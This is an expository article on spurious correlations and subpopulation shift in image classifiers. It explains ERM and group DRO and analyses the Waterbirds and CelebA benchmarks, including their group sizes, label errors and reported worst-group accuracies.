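# Spurious correlations and subpopulation shift in image classifiers, and the benchmarks built by hand to test for them

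## Groups, spurious attributes and shifts in their proportions

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, nowadays usually a neural network, until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The developers then measure accuracy on photographs they kept out of training. These usually come from the same collection, so a model that uses a pattern peculiar to that collection can be more accurate in both training and testing. For example, if the cows in the collection nearly always stand on grass, a model can score well by recognising grass.

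Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups in the data between training and test. Cows on sand might make up one in fifty training images but half of the test images. The model may have failed on them from the start, unnoticed because they were too few to affect its average accuracy much. Researchers have studied this problem under many names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals). They complain that each community mostly cites its own work.

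### Where the concern came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, although the makers of most of these collections had aimed for variety. The collections differed in the scenes people had selected, in how photographers framed them, and in which images served as examples of "not a car". These differences hurt car classifiers, whose average precision (a measure that rewards ranking true cars above other images) fell from a mean of 53.4% on test images from their own collection to 27.5% on images from the others. Networks can still tell larger collections apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reports 84.7% accuracy for modern networks guessing among three big web collections.

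The best-known anecdote, about wolves and snow, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper about a tool for explaining single predictions. The researchers picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background, at the bottom of the picture. They made it bad on purpose to test whether 27 graduate students would notice. Ten trusted it at first, and three still did after seeing which parts of the image its predictions were based on. Later papers, including Delzer and Bender's, cite the case alongside accidental failures. It is weaker evidence than those, because a deliberately biased training set doesn't show how often ordinary ones lead to such failures.

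The other stock example involves cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial labelling service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. Later retellings added camels. A handful of photographs is weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment was much larger and used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at twenty fixed sites. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the sites where it had trained and 41.04% wrong at new ones.

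### Labels, core features and groups

The label $y$ is the answer the classifier should return for an image $x$. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide the image into core features and attributes. The core features, $x_{\text{core}}$, determine the label; in a photo of a cow, they are the cow itself. Attributes, $a$, are properties such as the background or lighting, which can vary while the label stays the same. A spurious attribute, such as grass in photos of cows, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

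A group is usually one label together with one value of the spurious attribute. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) form a group for every such pair, so two animals and two backgrounds give four groups. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the same pair $(y, a)$ as the group label, which records the group an image belongs to. A minority group is one that is rare in the training data, often because it breaks the correlation, like the cows on sand. Yang and colleagues also allow coarser groups that depend on the label alone or on the attribute alone.

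A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model may or may not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decision on such a correlation.

Researchers use "spurious" in more than one sense. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or from a third factor that affects both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with a close reading of 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, were not what a person would use, or did harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Bright nights do not cause high tides, but the moon affects both,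 so a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night. Whether relying on grass is a fault in a cow classifier therefore depends on what its developer wants the classifier to do. The builder of a benchmark decides which attribute counts as spurious by choosing $a$, and that choice determines the groups.

### From average error to the worst group

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train. A loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a penalty, small if the output matches the label and large if it does not, and ERM selects the model $f$ with the lowest average penalty over the $n$ training images:

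$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The attribute does not appear in this formula, but it affects the result through the number of images in each group. If group $g$ supplies a fraction $\alpha_g$ of the images and $R_g(f)$ is the average loss on that group (its risk), then ERM minimises $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, so a group with 2% of the images has 2% of the weight.

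The same fractions describe the data as a whole. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of images and labels inside group $g$. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one, and subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$. Older statistical models of change do not describe this shift well. Covariate shift assumes that the probability of each label given an image stays the same, and label shift assumes that the distribution of images within each label stays the same. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out that a change in group proportions can break both assumptions. For example, if a larger share of the cows are on sand, the typical picture of a cow changes, and so does the probability that a blurred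 shape on sand is a cow.

This example uses invented figures to show what an average can hide. Suppose we test a classifier on 1,000 photographs, with each group in the same proportion as in the training data.

| Group (invented figures) | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Camel in desert | 460 | 451 | 98% |
| Camel on pasture | 40 | 22 | 55% |
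| Cow in desert | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 954 | 95.4% |

The average accuracy is 95.4%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 30%. Adjusted accuracy, which averages the four group accuracies with equal weight, is about 70%. In a region that is all desert, with as many cows as camels, the same classifier would get about 64% right. A second classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group would make 100 errors on these photographs, compared with 46 for the first, so a procedure that minimizes average error would select the first.

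The 30% comes from only twenty photographs, so its standard error is about ten percentage points. Such imprecision is a general problem with this measure. Delzer and Bender found that having too few minority images in the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, made that choice unreliable.

Suppose next that the developer does not know $\beta$ and wants a model that holds up whatever it turns out to be. For a fixed model the test risk is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$, a weighted average of the group risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so no choice of $\beta$ can push the test risk above that of the worst group. One choice does reach that level, namely the $\beta$ that puts all its weight there. Hence

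$$\sup_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) \;=\; \max_g R_g(f)$$

and the model that minimises the left side also minimises the right. Sagawa and colleagues argue it geometrically. The possible weights form a simplex (for four groups, a tetrahedron), the risk is linear in the weights, and a linear function on such a shape takes its maximum at a corner. Each corner is a test set made of a single group. In the invented example, no mixture of the four groups can push the error rate above 70%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is the training method that minimises the right-hand side directly, and it needs group labels to do so.

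The guarantee covers only changes in the groups' proportions. It assumes that each $P_g$ stays the same, so that the cows in the desert at test time resemble the few in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this assumption by altering the contents of the minority group, for instance the mix of bird species in it. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, an earlier method that had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, fell by about 34.7%. The guarantee also does not cover any group that the developer did not define.

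### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic ways the proportions can shift, and most real datasets combine several. They build on *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which distinguished spurious correlation, scarce attribute values and missing attribute values. In the table, $a'$ and $y'$ stand for a second attribute value and a second label.

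| Kind of shift | Picture | Condition in training | Condition in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Cows on grass, camels on sand | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | Both animals mostly by day, seldom by night | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | Nine cows for every camel | $p(y) \gg p(y')$ | The two are equal |
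| Unseen subgroup | No animal in snow until the test | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0$ |

The conditions come from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

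The first factor is the evidence from the animal, which Yang and colleagues assume is stable. The second reflects the influence of the attribute, and the third reflects the class frequencies. In the invented example, 92% of camels and 4% of cows stand in the desert, so a desert background multiplies the odds of "camel" by 23. A cow in the desert gets the right label only if the evidence from the animal outweighs that. Class imbalance acts the same way through the third factor, so having nine cows for every camel multiplies the odds of "cow" by nine.

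The condition for spurious correlation has to be read loosely, because if the core features fully determined the label, also knowing $y$ would add nothing and the two probabilities would be equal. In practice, Yang and colleagues measure the shift without $x_{\text{core}}$, using the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, which is 1 when the two are perfectly correlated. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) relates the correlation directly to the proportions for an attribute with two values. If the attribute agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the data and contradicts it in the rest, with balanced labels in both parts, the correlation is $2\rho - 1$. For example, if 94% of images follow the pattern, the correlation is 0.88. The paper also proves that, for the model with the lowest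 average risk, the minority's risk minus the majority's never decreases as $\rho$ rises from one half.

Some researchers do not count unseen subgroups as subpopulation shift. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use the term only when every test group also appears in training, and call the other case domain generalisation. In the mixture formula, domain generalisation means that $\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g > 0$ for some group $g$. The worst-group argument still holds in theory, but the developer has no images from which to estimate $R_g$. Wiles and colleagues require training to include at least two values of the attribute, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute does not matter.

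### Rare groups without a spurious correlation

Attribute imbalance is the kind most easily confused with spurious correlation, because both leave some group small. Suppose that 95% of the cows and 95% of the camels were photographed by day. The time of day then carries no information about the animal, and the second factor in the formula equals 1 both by day and by night. Yang and colleagues predict lower confidence for the rarer attribute value, but their formula implies this only if that value's share differs between the labels. The imbalance would not harm a classifier with unlimited data, but a real one may still fail at night because it has seen few animals in the dark.

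Satellite images give a real example of unequal accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise land use, and it was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The gap cannot all be attributed to the rarity of African images, because the test images also came from later years than the training images, and African scenes may be harder for other reasons.

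Better evidence comes from varying a group's share of the training data and measuring the model's accuracy on that group. *Representation Matters* (2021) concluded from theory and experiments that representation in the training data is fundamental to a model that works for everyone. But *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a group's share was crucial to accuracy in some cases and made no difference in others. It attributes this variation to how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation.

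In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 mixtures of four groups for each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many unequal mixtures matched the adjusted accuracy of the balanced mixture, which has equal shares of each group, and some beat it. In their idealised mathematical model, the balanced mixture had an adjusted accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixtures they tried scored above 0.918.

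## Waterbirds: cut-out birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from other photographs. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background, water or land, is the spurious attribute. Because the researchers chose the background for every image, they could control how closely it followed the label. A researcher who collects ordinary photographs has to accept whatever mixture of animals and backgrounds turns up, and some combinations, such as cows on beaches, are scarce.

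### Making the images

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels.

Sagawa and colleagues first reduced the 200 species to two labels. A bird is a waterbird if it is on their list of seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) or waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other bird is a landbird. The lists are based on the kind of bird, not where it lives, so some labels are odd. For example, *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, a 2021 paper that reuses the grouping, classifies the Ringed Kingfisher as a landbird, although kingfishers catch fish.

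Next, they used the masks to cut out each bird and paste it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. They took water backgrounds from the ocean and natural lake categories, and land backgrounds from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background.

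Waterbirds keeps CUB's official split between training and test photographs and sets aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation. This gives 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The total is 11,788, the number of photographs in CUB, so each photograph supplies one image.

In the validation and test sets, half of the waterbirds are on water and half on land, and likewise for the landbirds, instead of the 95/5 split used in training. The even split allows accuracy on the rare groups to be measured more precisely. Sagawa and colleagues report one worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which implies about 640 test images in that group. With the training proportions, there would have been about 64 images and the standard error would have been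 6 points. They could not balance CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, in the same way because they had no way to produce more pictures of its rare groups.

### What the background alone can achieve

A rule could label each image by its background alone, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. The table shows how this rule performs on the training images.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background rule |
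|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | All right |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | All right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | All wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | All wrong |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% right |

The rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%, and on none of the 240 in the two minority groups. On the test set it would be right exactly half the time. A training procedure that minimises average error can therefore gain at most 5 percentage points of training accuracy over the rule by using the bird's shape and plumage.

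The minority group makes up 1.6% of the training images with a land background (56 waterbirds out of 3,554 images) and 14.8% of those with a water background (184 landbirds out of 1,241). These shares differ because the dataset has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so Waterbirds combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance. Both the background and the class frequencies favour the wrong label for a waterbird on land, but only the background does for a landbird on water.

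### Why the average is weighted

A plain average over the balanced test set would not describe how a model does on data like its training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy $A_g$ on each test group and weight it by that group's share of the training set, $\alpha_g$:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \alpha_g A_g$$

With this weighting, the average estimates performance on new images in which 95% of the birds again have the usual background. Their conference slides give the test error on each group for a network trained with ERM, so readers can recompute the published average.

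| Group | Weight | Test error | Points of average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.4% | 0.29 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 5% | 1.10 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 40% | 0.47 |
| All | 100% | | 2.67 |

An error of 2.67% matches the published average accuracy of 97.3%. Waterbirds on land contribute less than half a percentage point of that error, even though the network misclassifies 40% of them. The average accuracy would have been 97.8% if the network had classified all of them correctly, and 96.6% if it had misclassified them all. Waterbirds on water add more than twice as much to the average error, although the network misclassifies only 5% of them.

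The choice of group weights matters when comparing average accuracies across papers. The same network would average about 87% if every image in the balanced test set counted equally. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on generating extra training images, lists an ERM model with a higher worst-group accuracy (73.2%) but an average of only 90.8%. That average is below the 95% that the background rule gets with training weights, which suggests that it is an unweighted average over the test images.

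### The original ERM results

Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on photographs. They trained it on Waterbirds for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). By then it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

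They also tried to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly by using two forms of regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. The first was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss and so favours small parameters. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0, average accuracy stayed high, at 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The second was early stopping after a single epoch, which gave an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

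These figures are close to the 95% average accuracy and zero worst-group accuracy that the background rule would produce. Accuracy was also low on the worst training group, the 56 waterbirds on land. The strongly penalised network classified 20 of them correctly (35.7%), and the network stopped after one epoch classified four (7.1%). When a network cannot fit every image, ERM leaves unfitted those that add least to the average loss. So ordinary regularisation, which is meant to help a model on new data, made accuracy on the worst group much lower. Accuracy on this group can therefore be low for two reasons. The fully trained network had fitted the 56 images without learning enough from them to recognise new ones, and the regularised networks had never fitted most of them.

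### Why later papers give other numbers

The 60.0% figure is now mostly of historical interest, because later ERM baselines on Waterbirds are usually higher. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 72.6% in *Just Train Twice* (2021), again with an average of 97.3%. Yang and colleagues, who compared many methods in one code base, report 69.1%, and Luo and colleagues report 73.2%. But *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) again reports 60%.

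Tuning explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate, penalty strength and stopping time for every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which favours settings where ERM does less badly on rare groups. This criterion cannot be the whole explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues also ran a wider search with worst-group validation accuracy as the stopping criterion, and their ERM model reached only 63.7%. The two teams presumably searched over different settings.

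Reported figures also vary by chance. The three ERM runs of Luo and colleagues had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so two teams with identical settings could easily report figures five points apart. The size of the test group doesn't explain this variation, since papers that use the standard test set share the same images.

The weaker group can change too. In the original results the network was right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 79% of landbirds on water, but Liu and colleagues found nearly equal accuracies of 72.6% and 73.3%. A new method's gain over ERM depends heavily on which baseline is used. A method that reaches 86% gains 26 points over a baseline of 60.0%, but only 13 over one of 73.2%.

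### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst group, which it estimates from the training images. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of them, its average training loss is

$$\hat R_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

and the method selects

$$\hat f_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_f \; \max_g \; \hat R_g(f)$$

The 56 waterbirds on land now count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and the group with the higher loss determines the value. Only training uses the group labels, and the finished classifier receives just the photograph.

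The maximum is awkward to optimise directly, because it can jump from one group to another as the model changes. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and alternate between adjusting the weights and adjusting the model. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an image from it.
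2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move. A high loss raises the weight more than a low one.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that image, with a step proportional to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

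If waterbirds on land keep producing high losses, their weight grows exponentially relative to the other groups' weights, and their images move the parameters more. Once their loss falls below that of another group, weight shifts to that group. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each iteration, and the researchers found it unstable in some settings. Their version took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. They proved that for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. A convex loss has no separate valleys where the optimiser could get stuck. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

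#### When every training image fits

A large network can bring the loss on every training image close to zero. Each group's training loss $\hat R_g$ is then also close to zero, as are the average and maximum of these losses. Such a network is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, so switching from ERM to group DRO need not change it. The errors on new images of waterbirds on land remain because they come from the gap between training and test accuracy, which neither objective measures.

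Sagawa and colleagues argue that group DRO fails in large networks unless it is combined with strong regularisation, but their Waterbirds results support this only in part. With standard settings, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy against 60.0% for ERM, although both had fitted the training set perfectly. The two methods update the network differently during training, and this seems to have affected the result. Group DRO clearly failed on CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group.

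Regularisation changes the comparison because the network can no longer fit all the training data. Some training loss remains, and the objective determines which group it falls on. Test accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows:

| Training | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
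| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best of a wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The gains of 63 and 79 points in the middle rows exaggerate the benefit, since nobody who cared about the worst group would choose those ERM models. The last row is a fairer comparison because the settings were chosen separately for each method. There, Group DRO's advantage is 28 points, or 19 if we use Liu and colleagues' 72.6% as the ERM score, and its average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

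The wider search also used a correction for the size of each group. Under the strong penalty, the smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's training loss:

$$\arg\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant $C$ must also be tuned, and $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The allowance is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps reducing the small group's raw loss even after it has dropped below that of the other groups. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ the adjustment was too large, and the model did worse on the large groups.

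#### Whether fixed weights would do

A simpler remedy is to draw training images from each group equally often. With the same kind of search, this reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. The standard errors are 1.3 and 1.1 points, so Waterbirds alone provides modest evidence that group DRO is better. Equal sampling had a higher average accuracy, 95.1% against 93.5%.

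Sagawa and colleagues also show that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution minimises the weighted average loss for some set of fixed group weights. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and equal sampling is only a guess at them. When the loss is not convex, suitable weights may not exist. Their counterexample has two data points and a model with one parameter. A compromise value of the parameter keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but every weighted average is lowest at a value that favours one point and gives the other a loss of 1.0. The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but it does not show how often they do so in image classifiers, and the three-point difference on Waterbirds suggests that they can come close to group DRO.

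Equal sampling and group DRO both rely on group labels. Waterbirds comes with these labels because its creators knew which background they had used for each bird, but someone has to add them to ordinary photographs. The 2022 paper on partial group labels tested what happens when many are missing. Group DRO reached 83% on the minority group with full labels but only about 44% with partial labels, below ERM's 60%. A modified method that trains against the worst plausible assignment of the missing labels reached about 65%.

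### Pasted birds, one cue and two classes

*ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, calls Waterbirds synthetic, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* calls it semi-synthetic. The composites look strange because the bird and the background come from photographs with different lighting and perspective, and some pairings, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, would not appear in a real photograph. One could object that a network's failure on such images reveals little about how it behaves on real ones.

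The birds in all four groups are pasted in the same way, so sharp outlines and mismatched lighting occur on waterbirds and landbirds alike and don't give away the label. These flaws are also present in both training and test images. Waterbirds on water differ systematically from waterbirds on land only in the scene behind them. Results on Waterbirds are therefore good evidence that an ERM-trained network will rely on a background that predicts the label. They are weaker evidence about how much this reliance matters in ordinary photographs, because the researchers set the strength of the correlation at 95% for the experiment rather than estimating it from wild birds.

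A related objection is that background is often legitimate evidence. Birdwatchers use habitat, and a duck-like shape on a lake probably is a duck. If the 95% pairing held wherever someone used the classifier, the ERM network would make fewer errors overall than the group DRO network, about 3% against 6.5%. The ERM network's reliance on background is a fault by the benchmark's definition, since the label depends only on the bird and the test set breaks the link between bird and background.

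The restriction to one cue and two classes is harder to defend. All the water scenes are oceans or lakes and all the land scenes are forests, so a network can probably separate them by coarse colour and texture. Real collections contain many cues at once, and a developer cannot define groups by a cue that nobody has noticed. Sagawa and colleagues tested imperfect groups on CelebA by replacing the true attribute with a related one and adding four irrelevant ones, and most of the gain remained. That result offers some reassurance, but only to a developer who already has a rough idea of the cue.

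The simplicity is also useful because a single known cue leaves few possible explanations for a low score on the minority groups, and researchers can vary that cue directly. The released code includes scripts for changing the backgrounds and group sizes. Waterbirds works well as a controlled experiment on one mechanism, but using its scores to rank methods for general use requires evidence from other datasets.

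### The balanced validation set

The validation set contains as many waterbirds on land as on water, while the training set has nineteen on water for each one on land. A developer who tunes a model on the validation set therefore has more information about the rare groups than a random sample of the training data would provide. Sagawa and colleagues point this out, and explain that they balanced the set to make the choice of settings stable when comparing training methods. They expected tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier.

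A validation set of 1,199 images in the training proportions would include about 14 waterbirds on land. One more correct answer would raise that group's measured accuracy by seven percentage points, twice the difference between group DRO and equal sampling. The developer would often pick the wrong settings by chance, and early stopping would be especially unreliable because it requires choosing a particular epoch.

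Methods that use no group labels in training also have this advantage. Liu and colleagues train a first network with ERM, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a second network with those images repeated many times. This raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, but they used the validation set's group labels to tune the method. Luo and colleagues object that hand-balanced validation sets don't exist in realistic settings. They cluster the training images by appearance, generate artificial pictures for each cluster, and use a balanced set of these to refit the last layer of the network, a technique that a later section explains. They report 89.5% worst-group accuracy, so a method can do well without a hand-balanced validation set, at least when the cue is as visible as a forest or a lake.

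*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) ran a harsher test. It removed one group from training, landbirds on water according to the main text, and chose the settings on validation data that resembled the training data. ERM classified 54.8% of the missing group correctly and group DRO 47.9%, with standard errors or deviations of several points. The best of the thirteen methods reached 68.6%. The experiment changed both the training set and the validation set, so these figures are not comparable with the usual ones, and we can't tell which change lowered accuracy. Group DRO's low score is unsurprising, since it had no images from which to estimate the missing group's loss.

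### Errors in the bird labels

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) report two kinds of error in the Waterbirds dataset. Some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names. Some of the Places backgrounds also already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could show a waterbird in the background as well as the pasted landbird. They corrected the labels, removed the pictures with extra birds by hand and published the corrected dataset.

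The list of 36 "seabirds" in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, which follows the original grouping, shows which species are probably involved. It includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, which are songbirds that don't live on water. "Western" and "Eastern" both end in "tern", so the most likely explanation is that a program searched the species names for "tern" and matched these birds along with the actual terns.

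CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so three species would supply roughly 180 images, or about one in fifteen of those labelled "waterbird". Their effect on the benchmark is not obvious. If a classifier correctly calls a meadowlark in a forest a landbird, the test counts an error in the group of waterbirds on land. A network can learn these species as exceptions, because they have the same wrong label in training, but it sees few of them on land backgrounds, perhaps four of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

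On the cleaned dataset, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO. The ERM figure is about eight points above the 72.6% and 73.2% that other teams reached with ERM without reporting any such corrections. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compare it with the original 60%, which came from another team's training run, and so overstate how much of the original failure was due to label errors and stray birds. Running the same code on both versions of the dataset would separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the training set-up. Even so, group DRO beats ERM by only 8.5 points on the cleaned images, compared with 28 in the original search, and the group DRO figure has a spread of 3.1 points.

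CUB may contain labeling errors. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) notes that its photographs came from Flickr and that paid online workers filtered them without expert supervision. Most such errors would not affect Waterbirds, because confusing two gulls or two warblers leaves the label "waterbird" or "landbird" unchanged.

The grouping mistakes are easy to check because the copy of Waterbirds on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lists each image's species next to its label. Yet a table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee as a water bird, four years after the corrected version appeared. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a paper that reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds needs to specify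 which version it used.

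## CelebA: hair colour and gender taken from existing labels

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, released in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes. Every photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Pointy Nose". A researcher can turn such a collection into a test for spurious correlations by choosing two labels, one for the classifier to predict and one as the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues chose "Blond_Hair" as the label to predict and "Male" as the spurious attribute. Earlier work had found that classifiers can learn associations between labels and demographic traits, and CelebA has few blond men.

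This pair is one choice among the 1,560 combinations of a target and a spurious attribute that CelebA's 40 attributes allow, and the code that Sagawa and colleagues released lets users pick another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of images, points out that CelebA has no designated target. It uses "Male" as the target and averages its results over the other 39 attributes.

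### The four groups

CelebA comes with an official split into training, validation and test images. *ExMap* lists the group sizes:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
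| All | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The correlation in CelebA is lopsided, while the one in Waterbirds is symmetrical. In the CelebA training set, 94% of blond people are women, but people who are not blond are split almost evenly between women and men. The correlation is also weaker overall, with a coefficient of 0.31 between label and attribute, compared with 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set.

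Gender alone does not improve a classifier's accuracy, because most women, like most men, are not blond. The best rule based only on gender answers "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85.1% of the time. Gender becomes useful in combination with the hair. By the rearrangement of Bayes' rule given earlier, the attribute "male" divides the odds of "blond" by 8.4, and the class frequencies divide them by another 5.7. Without any evidence from the hair, the odds against "blond" are therefore about 48 to 1 for a man and about 3 to 1 for a woman. A classifier that minimises average error will need much stronger evidence from the hair to label a man "blond" than to label a woman "blond", so it will tend to misclassify men whose hair is a borderline blond.

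### No way to add blond men

Sagawa and colleagues could not produce more photographs of blond men, so they could not balance the validation and test sets as they had for Waterbirds. They kept the official split, which has roughly the same proportions in the training, validation and test sets. The validation set has 182 photographs of blond men for tuning a model, and the final score depends on 180 others in the test set. Each of those 180 photographs changes the measured accuracy on blond men by 0.56 percentage points, and a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points.

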